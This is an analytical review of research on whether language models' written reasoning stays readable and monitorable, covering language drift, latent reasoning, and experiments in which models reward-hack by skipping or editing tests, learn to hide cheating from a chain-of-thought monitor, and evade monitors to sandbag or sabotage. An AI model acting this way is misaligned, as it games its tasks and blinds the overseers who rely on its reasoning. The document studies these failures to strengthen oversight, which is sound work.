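Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, collect several cases from reasoning models. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. When DeepSeek added a penalty for this, the text became more readable but performance fell, consistent with the idea of a legibility penalty. Sullivan and Koller aren't sure that mixing languages counts as drift, because bilingual people do it too. A passage from METR's evaluation of GPT-5 is harder to explain that way. It includes the lines "Ear illusions." and "But forging above", the second followed by stray quotation marks.

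The most detailed evidence concerns o3. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI looked for reasoning about how someone might grade or oversee the model. It examined versions saved during reinforcement learning on difficult tasks, before any safety training. Early in training, o3 rarely used the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". Later it used them more often, and increasingly to mean something outside the scenario that was checking or scoring it.

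The researchers had to read a lot of text by hand to notice these words. A search for "reward" or "test" would have missed them, even though a model's thoughts about its grader are among the most important things for a monitor to catch. The model also used "Redwood", as in Redwood Research, to refer to various things related to deception, evaluation or alignment. In the five tests that OpenAI studied most closely, it wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI".

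Much of o3's reasoning remains understandable despite its strange grammar. For example, when it considered whether anyone would notice a forbidden use of code, it wrote "They can inspect vantage of conversation". Words with shifted meanings, such as "scoreboard", may be a bigger problem for oversight than gibberish such as "Ear illusions", because they look like ordinary usage and a reader may not notice that anything is wrong.

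### Do the unreadable parts help?

If unreadable passages are useful to a model, developers will lose performance by removing them. According to Sullivan and Koller, Jose found in a 2025 paper that cutting such passages from the reasoning of leading models considerably harmed the models' performance. Sullivan and Koller conclude that the models could still read text that people could not.

But cutting a passage also shortens the reasoning and leaves a gap, and either change might hurt performance even if the passage meant nothing. Rewording the passage in plain English would be a better test. A participant in an online debate about these findings said that rewording restored performance in some of Jose's cases. If so, plain English could have served the same purpose in those cases.

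Some odd words look more like filler. The finished version of o3 sometimes repeats "disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadow" in long runs. When one user put such words in a prompt, o3 ignored them and did the task. When the user substituted other random words, o3 commented on them and they affected its output. The trial was informal, and a word may play a different role in a prompt than in the model's own reasoning. But the result suggests that o3 had learned to ignore these words, which would be strange if they carried much meaning.

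The debate was mainly about whether reinforcement learning produces drift by default. One side argued that training on outcomes changes the meanings of words unless developers prevent it, and cited o3's reasoning before its safety training. The other side replied that models from many other companies, some more capable than o3, reason in much more readable English. On this view, o3's language is an accident of how OpenAI trained it.

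Published evidence can't easily settle this, because outsiders usually don't know what training a company applied to the reasoning. Other companies may have rewarded readable reasoning or started from readable examples. A capable model with readable reasoning is therefore compatible with both views, though it does count against the stronger claim that a capable model's reasoning has to be unreadable.

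### What theory says about drift

Sullivan and Koller tried to settle part of the question mathematically. They define the language drift of a model π as

LD(π) = E_x [ D_KL( P_HL(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) ) ]

Here x is a prompt, and P_HL gives the probability that people would write each possible combination of reasoning and answer. D_KL measures how far the model's probabilities are from the human ones, and E_x averages over prompts. Drift is large when the model has almost stopped producing text that people would write. Nobody can calculate P_HL, so the definition is useful only in proofs.

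When the reward depends only on a correct answer y, its expected value for one prompt is

π(y | x) = Σ_z π(z | x) × π(y | x, z)

where z is the reasoning. The sum runs over every possible text, so the reward is the same whichever texts the model uses to reach the answer. Sullivan and Koller prove that drift can therefore grow without limit while the reward holds steady or rises. Training on worked solutions is different because the model has to imitate a fixed set of texts, which puts a ceiling on drift. The proof shows that outcome rewards permit drift, which supports the 2022 commenter only in part. It does not show that they cause it.

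Under a further theorem, any limit on drift also limits the highest reward a model can reach. Sullivan and Koller go too far in concluding from this that developers can't keep reasoning monitorable at the frontier without losing performance. Their measure of drift covers the answers as well as the reasoning, so being right more often than people counts as a departure from human language. If people solve a problem half the time, a model that solves it 99% of the time has a drift of at least 1.6, and one that solves it 99.99% of the time has a drift of at least 3.9, even if both write perfect English.

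Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in this theorem can come entirely from the answers, but argue that on problems people can't solve, human reasoning would mostly be wrong, so a model that wrote such reasoning and then gave the right answer must be using the words in a new sense. But the model could also use ordinary English to write correct reasoning that people rarely think of, as a good mathematician does. They also say they don't know how much drift a practical level of performance requires, and they have not yet tested the theorem by experiment.

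### Measuring drift in small models

Sullivan and Koller tested whether a model's language drifts when it has to learn something new. If the model already has the skill, reinforcement learning can make it use that skill more reliably with little change to its language. They trained three small models on school maths problems, using either reinforcement learning or worked solutions, with five runs of each.

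To measure legibility, they cut each piece of reasoning at ten points and gave the text before each cut to three other language models, without the original question. Those models predicted the first model's final answer, whether or not it was correct. If the reasoning was legible, their predictions should improve as they received more of it. The last column of the table compares these predictions for the two kinds of training. A negative number means reinforcement learning produced the less legible text.

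| Model | Accuracy before training | After reinforcement learning | After worked solutions | Difference in legibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 |

The figures from before training count an answer as correct even if the model kept writing after it, as untrained models tend to do. Qwen could already solve most of the problems, and its text stayed as legible when it was trained with reinforcement learning as when it was trained on worked solutions. Llama and Gemma had more to learn, and their text became harder to follow with reinforcement learning. Sullivan and Koller found the same pattern when they compared versions with similar accuracy.

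The experiment fits their explanation, but three models are too few to rule out other explanations. Poor reasoning can also look like drift on this test. Llama still got 77% of the problems wrong after reinforcement learning, and a reader may fail to guess its answer because the steps don't lead to it. In one of their examples, the model confuses the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it. They treat this as a change in what the words refer to, but it might just be a mistake.

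With Llama and Gemma, models from separate reinforcement learning runs were also worse at interpreting each other's reasoning than models trained on worked solutions were, which suggests that the reasoning drifted differently in each run. A developer therefore can't assume that a second model trained on the same data will be able to monitor the first. Qwen models again didn't have this problem.

### Training a model to stay readable

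Tandem training uses a similar idea to limit drift. In *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a stronger model writes the reasoning during training, but a weaker one can take over at the end of any word. Training updates only the stronger model, based on the reward the pair earns. If the stronger model uses words in a way the weaker one can't follow, the weaker one is more likely to make a mistake, which lowers the pair's reward.

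Ordinary reinforcement learning made the stronger model use some tokens much more or much less often than the weaker model. Among the tokens whose frequency had changed most, 91% moved back toward the weaker model's usage under tandem training. The larger the change in a token's frequency, the more of it tended to disappear, with a correlation of −0.60.

This answers part of the 2022 commenter's worry about penalties that preserve only the appearance of human reasoning, because text that merely looks normal would not help the partner continue it. But two models can use the same words equally often and combine them differently, so these figures alone don't establish that the weaker model understands the text. Text that suits a weaker model also may not suit a human reader. The approach still looks promising because it rewards the model for writing something another reader can use, rather than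 for avoiding suspicious phrases.

### Reasoning without text

In latent reasoning, a model reasons through its internal states instead of in text, so those steps leave no text to read. The best-known early method is COCONUT, which Hao and colleagues at Meta introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. For a number of steps, the model uses its final internal state, instead of a token, as the next input. It then goes back to writing and gives its answer. Hao and colleagues call the latent steps a continuous chain of thought, because the internal numbers can vary smoothly while a token has to be one item from a fixed list.

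The appeal of reasoning in an internal code is efficiency. *Worries about latent reasoning in LLMs* points out that a model reasoning in English uses computation on words like "the" and "is", which do little to advance the argument, and that some useful thoughts may be impossible to express in language. *An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures* ("neuralese" is a common name for such codes) compares today's models to a person with short-term memory loss who has to write everything down. The person can make progress this way, but remembering would be much easier.

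An internal state of 16,384 numbers with 8 bits each could hold 131,072 bits, about 8,000 times the 16 bits of a single token. Nobody knows how much of that capacity a model could use. Roger's point about noise applies here, since an internal state also passes on errors that choosing a single word would have removed.

Quanta Magazine (2025) reported on two papers whose models continued to reason in internal numbers before producing text. It described these models as more efficient and better at reasoning than standard models, though still fairly basic.

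Later methods suggest a way around Roger's main obstacle. He thought a model would get too little reward while it was still developing the circuits to use a richer channel. CODI trains the same network to solve problems both with written steps and with a few internal states, and pushes its internal numbers just before the answer to match in the two cases. The model can then learn from its own written reasoning instead of having to discover a new way of reasoning by trial and error. SIM-CoT adds a second network that tries to reconstruct each written step from the corresponding internal state.

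### What monitors lose when the text disappears

*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, August 2026) compared how well monitors work on written and latent reasoning, using versions of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters. On school maths, the model got 26% right without reasoning, 62% with written steps and about 56% with each of two latent methods. Latent reasoning therefore gave most of the benefit of written reasoning in maths, with far fewer steps. On common-sense questions, the model did best without reasoning, at 68%, and worst with written steps, at 63%.

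To test the monitors, the researchers added a sentence in which the user suggested an answer. They counted a model as relying on this hint only if it changed its answer to the suggested one. The suggested answer was always correct, because a model would rarely give a particular wrong answer without a hint, so a monitor could detect the influence of a wrong suggestion from the answer alone. Some of the models hardly used the hints at first, so the researchers trained all of them to rely on hints to varying degrees.

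The monitor saw only the run with the hint. Its score is the chance that it ranks a case where the model relied on the hint above one where it did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The table shows averages for monitors that the researchers trained on labelled examples. The scores on familiar questions are calculated from the reported scores on new questions and the reported change between the two.

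| Reasoning | What the monitor reads | Maths, familiar | Maths, new | Common sense, familiar | Common sense, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written | Steps and answer | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Written | Internal numbers at the answer | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Latent (CODI) | Answer only | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Latent (CODI) | Internal steps turned into words | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
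| Latent (CODI) | Internal numbers at the answer | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Latent (SIM-CoT) | Answer only | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Latent (SIM-CoT) | Internal steps turned into words | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Latent (SIM-CoT) | Internal numbers at the answer | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

Written steps helped the monitor in maths because the model often contradicted them. It might calculate 50 and then answer 60, as the user had suggested. The answer conflicted with the last calculated step in 79% of cases where the model relied on the hint, and in 4% of the others. On common-sense questions, the model could easily write a plausible argument for the suggested answer. The reasoning failed to mention that answer in only 26% of cases where the model relied on the hint, compared with 7% of the others. When the researchers replaced the reasoning in the reliance cases with reasoning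 from unrelated questions, so that it conflicted with the answer, the monitor's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

Turning the internal steps into words worked in maths, where it often produced numbers from the calculation, but on common-sense questions it mostly produced unreadable fragments. The network that SIM-CoT trains to reconstruct written steps did no better, producing the same uninformative phrase about "People" every time. Training each internal step to match a written one did not make the model easier to monitor.

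Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the monitor's access to the network's internal numbers matter more than whether the reasoning is written or latent. That is a fair reading of the scores on familiar questions, but the comparison leaves out an important advantage of text for oversight: a language model can read it without being trained as a monitor. The monitors in the table learned from labelled examples of the behaviour they were looking for, and a developer won't have many examples of a model planning to escape. An untrained language model could score about 0.88 by reading the written maths steps. No comparable untrained monitor was available for the internal numbers.

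The monitor that read SIM-CoT's internal numbers also did worryingly worse on new common-sense questions. Its score fell from 0.78 to 0.53, barely better than guessing, although the behaviour to detect was the same. Ferreira and colleagues tested only one small base model, and they don't know whether the signal would remain after reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for hiding it.

### Designs that favour text

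Some researchers want to make written reasoning more attractive to developers before latent reasoning replaces it. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* warns that developers may soon switch to latent reasoning, and that much less work goes into preventing this than into keeping written reasoning honest. The paper proposes an early-exit design that skips layers on easy tokens, which developers might adopt just to save computation. They could then adjust a setting to make the model exit earlier, and so write out more of its reasoning, where the stakes are high.

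The savings would have to be much larger to influence that decision. At the setting the team chose, the model stopped early on 47% of tokens, but mostly between layers 20 and 25 of 28, so nearly the whole network still ran. A more cautious setting kept the text almost as coherent as the original model's but skipped only 4.6% of the layers. If the decision depends on computing costs, a design that makes models write more has to compete with latent methods, which can replace a long text with a handful of internal states.

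Ferreira and colleagues suggest combining written and latent steps, or reserving some of the internal states and training them to be easy to monitor. Either approach might preserve more oversight than fully latent reasoning. Both are proposals for future work, and it is not clear that a model would put the information an overseer needs into the part set aside for monitoring.

### Whether leading developers use it

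It is unclear whether any leading developer has deployed a model that reasons mostly in internal numbers. The closest reported case is GPT-6 Astra, which reportedly uses recurrent depth, a technique that Ferreira and colleagues treat as a form of latent reasoning. The depth Pachocki gave for Astra would allow some repetition of layers, but not thousands of hidden steps between tokens.

Astra still writes a chain of thought, so any latent reasoning would supplement the text. Google's DiffusionGemma is another partial case, because researchers disagree about how much of its hidden computation people can interpret.

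## Reading, filtering and training on the reasoning

Complete and legible reasoning improves safety only if someone reads it and acts on what they find. To meet this third requirement, Lanham suggested either blocking actions whose reasoning looks bad or training the model to write reasoning that people approve of. Blocking has worked fairly well in tests, but training on the reasoning can teach the model to leave out the signs of bad behavior that a reader would look for.

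### Catching cheating from the reasoning

The best-known test took place while OpenAI was training its most capable model at the time. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) looked for reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The model had to add features to a program so that it passed a set of automatic tests. GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, read each attempt and looked for signs of cheating.

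During training, the model found two tricks that worked almost everywhere. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other raised an error that made the testing software skip the tests. Both leave an obvious trace in the code, so the researchers could find them afterwards with a simple text search and use the results to grade two versions of the monitor.

| What GPT-4o read | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Both tricks together | Alarms that matched one of the tricks |
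|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Reasoning, actions and outputs | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

The last column understates how often the alarms were right, because the monitors were looking for cheating of any kind. Without the reasoning, GPT-4o missed most of the early exits even though the command was in the code it read. A short command is probably easy to overlook in a long series of edits, while the reasoning tends to include its purpose.

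The monitor also caught tricks that worked only on particular problems. The model sometimes wrote empty functions where the tests checked little, or recovered the reference solution from compiled files left behind by mistake. In one case, it made its own copy of a software library to replace the functions that checked its work. GPT-4o detected the skipped tests before the researchers did. Even the smaller GPT-4o-mini caught some of the cheating, which supports Lanham's hope that the tools could be simpler than the model they oversee.

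The 95% applies only to tricks that a text search can find, and nobody knows how many others both the search and the monitor missed. The researchers found few of these by hand but had not yet looked systematically.

### When the monitor has what it needs and still fails

Baker and colleagues argue that developers should care about monitorability more than faithfulness, because a model affects the world only through its outputs. They define faithfulness relative to what the monitor is meant to detect. For example, reasoning is faithful with respect to cheating if it contains all the information relevant to predicting whether the model cheated. A monitor can still fail if it can't use that information, as when the reasoning is in French and the monitor works only in English. If a second monitor succeeds, the information must have been there, but if every monitor fails, the information may be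 missing or the monitors may be unable to use it.

In the security study by Li and colleagues, a jury of language models judged analyses written by three models. Although the jury had the code and a reference answer, it marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect, and it rated many analyses partly correct. When the researchers made it quote code as evidence for each claim, it accepted almost nothing as correct. A human expert was able to make some use of the same material, agreeing moderately with the original human labels (0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The jury scored about 0.15 against either person.

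In their other study, the monitor judged every case correctly. Seven different analyses of the network did not isolate a compact mechanism behind the behaviour, possibly because the computation is spread across the network.

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, help explain how a monitor can look better than it is. They collected 237 solutions to hard physics problems, written by three leading models in numbered steps. Physicists and language models looked for the first false step in each, and the lead author settled disagreements. The answer was wrong in 83 solutions, and in another 24 it was right but the reasoning contained an error. Those 24 resemble reward hacking, because the process was bad but the result doesn't show it.

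Eight monitors then looked for errors in the solutions, with and without being given the correct answer. Their score was the average of the share of faulty solutions they flagged and the share of sound ones they passed. Being given the correct answer raised this score from 0.637 to 0.796. But it improved error detection only when the solution's final answer was wrong, where the monitors caught 30 percentage points more errors. When the final answer was right but the reasoning was faulty, they caught 8 points fewer, a difference that could be due to chance.

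The researchers then gave seven of the monitors false answers. When they told the monitors that a solution's wrong answer was correct, the monitors flagged the solution 66 points less often than when they had the true answer, and 39 points less often than when they had no answer. When the solution was sound but the researchers told the monitors that a different, wrong answer was correct, the monitors flagged it 58 points more often. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the monitor reported an error in the middle of the working, where there was none.

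The labels for the 24 critical solutions are less certain than the rest, since the author had to settle 16 of them. But the effect of changing the supplied answer doesn't depend on those labels, and it was in the same direction for all seven monitors.

Finding a sentence in which a model says it will fudge a test is much easier than checking an argument in physics. GPT-4o's success is therefore little evidence of how well a monitor would judge a subtle plan. Catching the unintended side effects that worried Wentworth would also require checking the argument.

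### Blocking and repairing

To test a filter, Baker and colleagues trained a less advanced model on similar programming tasks. They instructed it not to edit the tests but left it able to. An attempt counted as cheating if it passed the edited tests but failed once the researchers restored the originals. As training went on, the model cheated more and wrote openly that it was going to. Halfway through training, GPT-4o could catch almost all the cheating by reading only the model's reasoning.

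The researchers then simulated Lanham's proposal by letting the model make up to 32 attempts at a task, stopping when the monitor accepted one. Few of the accepted solutions were cheats, but by the middle of training, the model often couldn't produce an acceptable solution within the limit. In this situation, the filter blocks bad work, but the developer still lacks a model that does the task.

OpenAI now uses alarms in a similar way during its own work. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the company halts a flagged process if its staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Half an hour may be enough for a long project, but a fast attack could be over by then. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, OpenAI believes its monitoring would probably have caught the agents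 that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, but the monitoring was not running at the time.

Developers can also respond to an alarm by fixing the flaw that made the cheating possible. When the monitor flagged the early exits and skipped tests, OpenAI's researchers fixed the bugs behind them, and both tricks quickly became rare. The model then learned from a better test, with no penalty on its written reasoning. Baker and colleagues point out that even this puts slight pressure on the reasoning, because developers fix only the flaws that the monitor helps them find, and a trick that the model never mentions can keep earning rewards. They had seen no evidence of this effect.

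### Putting the verdict into the reward

Lanham warned that training on the reasoning might teach a model to obscure it, and her critics shared the worry. If training penalizes bad thoughts that appear in the reasoning, a model can avoid the penalty by no longer having those thoughts or by no longer writing them down, and it earns the same reward either way.

To find out which happens, Baker and colleagues changed the reward so that an attempt had to pass the tests without being flagged by GPT-4o. Early in training, the model solved more problems honestly than one trained without the monitor, and cheated no more often. With further training, it still cheated less than the other model, but at a significant rate, and GPT-4o caught almost none of the cheating. In a typical example, the model considered several ways to fix the program and planned to recheck certain functions, then changed a test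 so that it would pass whatever the program did.

Filtering didn't solve this problem, because the model had learned to write reasoning that passed the filter. About a quarter of the way through training, the share of cheats among the solutions that passed began to rise quickly. It stayed low for the model trained without the monitor.

In this experiment, the researchers knew when the model was cheating because they could restore the tests, so they could have stopped training while it was still helping. A developer with only the monitor would see fewer alarms and more passing tests, and would conclude that training was going well.

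The cheat was simple enough that the model didn't need to reason about it in writing, and the monitor couldn't see the edited tests. So the experiment shows that training can remove a model's tendency to write down its intentions, but not that it can teach a model to hide a plan that needs written steps. Baker and colleagues expect that as models improve, they will be able to cheat in more ways without readable reasoning. The result doesn't undermine Roger's argument about very long plans, but that argument offers little help with a model that edits a test without writing about it.

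The result also complicates the case for process supervision, which Ought had described as "safety by construction". Using a monitor's assessment of the reasoning as part of the reward is a form of process supervision, and here it made the process harder to see. Baker and colleagues would leave the reasoning largely unrestricted, even if the model is then slightly less capable or costs more to run. They call this trade-off a monitorability tax, and suggest that supervising only part of the reasoning might reduce it.

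Training can also shape reasoning without penalizing what a monitor flags. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes teaching o3 and o4-mini to read rules against scheming and reason about them before acting. In tests, this cut the rate at which the models deliberately withheld or distorted relevant information from 13% to 0.4% for o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But some serious failures remained, and the models may have improved partly because they got better at recognizing tests. OpenAI adds that its results depend on being able to read and trust the reasoning. The reasoning may be harder to trust when the training being evaluated also changes it.

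### Roger's error rates

Roger made a small calculation, in a footnote to his proposal, that shows how much depends on this. Suppose a system produces one deceptive plan an hour for ten years, and the overseers miss one plan in a million. Ten years is 87,600 hours, so the probability of missing at least one plan is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^87,600 ≈ 0.08

Roger then supposed that developers give the model feedback whenever they catch a plan, and that each catch lengthens the wait for the next plan by 1%. The first wait is one hour, the second 1.01 hours, and so on. The number of plans, n, that fit into ten years comes from

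1 + 1.01 + 1.01² + … + 1.01ⁿ⁻¹ = (1.01ⁿ − 1) / 0.01 = 87,600

which gives n ≈ 681. The probability of missing at least one is then about 681 in a million, or nearly 0.0007. Roger gave 0.0006. By the end of the ten years, the system produces a plan only about once every five weeks.

The lower figure assumes that the overseers go on missing one plan in a million while developers train the model on the plans they catch. This is the kind of training that made GPT-4o nearly useless as a monitor in the experiment by Baker and colleagues. The miss rate wouldn't have to rise nearly that far to cancel the benefit. If each catch also made the next plan 1% more likely to escape, the expected number of missed plans would be

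10⁻⁶ × (1 + 1.01 + 1.01² + … + 1.01⁶⁸⁰) ≈ 0.088

and the probability of missing at least one would be back at 0.08. Yet even at the end of the ten years, the overseers would still catch more than 99.9% of the plans.

A fall in alarms from one an hour to one every five weeks wouldn't show whether the model had stopped making most of its plans or was still making them without writing them down.

The figure of 0.08 doesn't have this weakness, because it involves no training. But it depends on a miss rate far lower than any published monitor has achieved. GPT-4o missed the two common tricks 5% of the time. At one plan an hour, a monitor with that miss rate would have a 71% chance of missing at least one on the first day. GPT-4o was working from a simple prompt, while Roger imagined a much more careful system in which several teams of people would inspect critical texts. But his calculation also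 treats each miss as independent, and a monitor that misses one kind of plan will probably miss that kind again.

It is a severe assumption that a system would make such a plan every hour for ten years, since Roger himself wanted people to shut down any system that often thought about such things. If overseers follow that advice, catching the first few plans matters more than catching later ones.

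### Accidental and indirect pressure

A developer that intends not to reward or penalize a model's reasoning can still do so by mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes several cases in which the reasoning was visible to whatever scored a model's attempts. With Claude Opus 4, Anthropic seems to have been unclear about whether it wanted to prevent this. A later technical error affected a very small share of Opus 4.6's training, near the end. A larger error affected about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 before anyone noticed.

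Redwood Research thinks the larger error should have been easy to find. If 8% of episodes are affected, a random sample of 100 has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of containing no affected episodes. An automatic check could also change only the reasoning in an attempt and test whether the score changes.

The same article praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of the reward. OpenAI then built a system to detect accidental grading of reasoning, ran it on past training and found some cases. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses the company's conclusion that these mistakes probably did little harm. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts. OpenAI found no clear effect of the reasoning on the scores, and its overall measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant. OpenAI also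 repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant without the mistake and got a similar result.

The reviewer largely agreed, writing that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern. The remaining worry is about rare statements. Suppose a model mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader penalizes only those. That is 1.5% × 0.1%, or 15 attempts in a million (the review's own figure is ten times too high). The model might learn to stop mentioning the wish without any change in its average scores. Developers now use so much reinforcement learning that even this small pressure could add up to more training than most published experiments have applied.

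The reviewer put the chance of something like this at around 3%. Even then, the reasoning would probably reveal a harmful action when the model attempted one. But developers would lose the earlier evidence that it wanted to act harmfully, and later models trained on the model's text might inherit the problem.

Indirect pressures may matter more than these accidents. Training a model to give acceptable answers can also change its reasoning, since the same network produces both. A researcher who co-wrote Redwood's earlier article guesses that this is the main reason Anthropic's models seem to write out less of their reasoning than OpenAI's. Baker and colleagues also mention pressure from length penalties and from ratings by users who have seen a summary of the reasoning. Hiding the reasoning from the graders is therefore a sensible precaution, but it doesn't guarantee that the reasoning stays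 informative.

### OpenAI's account of its own practice

OpenAI has widened its monitoring as its models have taken on longer tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long tasks failed in ways the company had not anticipated in its tests. OpenAI paused internal access to the model, then restored it in limited form after making changes that included monitoring whole sequences of actions.

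OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes monitoring whenever outside customers let the model operate tools. It also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its reasoning and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. When OpenAI told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught and sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden inside ordinary text, and takes this to mean that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

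OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. But *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the system card as reporting that Astra's reasoning also contained less incriminating information in OpenAI's standard evaluations. That result is more worrying for an overseer, because models in ordinary use aren't told to hide anything.

It also makes some of the favourable results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may well have behaved better, as OpenAI's other tests suggest. But if the flags depended partly on the written reasoning, a model that writes less of it would receive fewer flags for the same behaviour.

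OpenAI calls alignment its primary protection and monitoring an additional layer, and wants ways to check alignment that use evidence beyond the model's reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), which protection comes first depends on the stage. During training, when OpenAI is less sure of a model's alignment, it relies more on monitoring and on isolating the model from the internet. It measures monitorability during training and again before release. It has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough for its next use.

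### Five things to disclose

Outsiders can't check most of these claims, because they come from the companies' own tests. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, updated after Astra's release, proposes a regular set of figures for developers to publish. It identifies five conditions that monitoring depends on and gives one indicator for each, chosen from 21 candidates.

| Condition | How it can fail | What developers would disclose |
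|---|---|---|
| The model reasons in text and needs to for complex work | It reasons in internal numbers | Access for qualified outsiders to the raw reasoning and details of the design |
| The text is in readable human language | The language drifts | A legibility score on a standard scale |
| The text reflects the actual computation | The model explains its answer after the fact or hides its intentions | Scores on a varied set of faithfulness tests |
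| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | The monitor is too weak or cooperates with the model | The share of harmful behaviour that escapes it |
| Reading the reasoning adds to watching actions | The reasoning is too poor to help | The difference between monitors with and without the reasoning |

In the first experiment by Baker and colleagues, the monitor missed 5% of the uses of the two tricks, and reading the reasoning improved detection by 35 percentage points. A developer needs both figures, because a monitor with a 5% miss rate might have caught the other 95% from the actions alone, in which case the reasoning would have added very little.

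The authors found that each of the five indicators had been reported by at least one of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but that none of the three had reported all five. The authors don't prescribe particular tests, which leaves room for better ones and makes the figures harder to game, but readers can't easily compare companies' scores.

None of the five indicators covers whether graders saw the reasoning during training. An indicator for this would be worth adding, because OpenAI's monitorability score barely moved when graders did see the reasoning, and the score could have missed a rare but important change.

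The authors hope that publication will make it embarrassing for a company to let monitorability decline. They concede that OpenAI reported Astra's decline, attracted criticism and released the model anyway. Google DeepMind has also described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models, though still legible and informative. The authors therefore recommend repeating their audit with deeper access, for example through evaluators working inside the companies.

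OpenAI took a step in this direction in November by signing agreements with four outside groups, though they give less access than its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised (thezvi, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). One of the groups, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months to assess whether training gave the models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, and whether the reasoning behind such subversion would be detectable. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it cannot request removals just because a finding is unfavourable.
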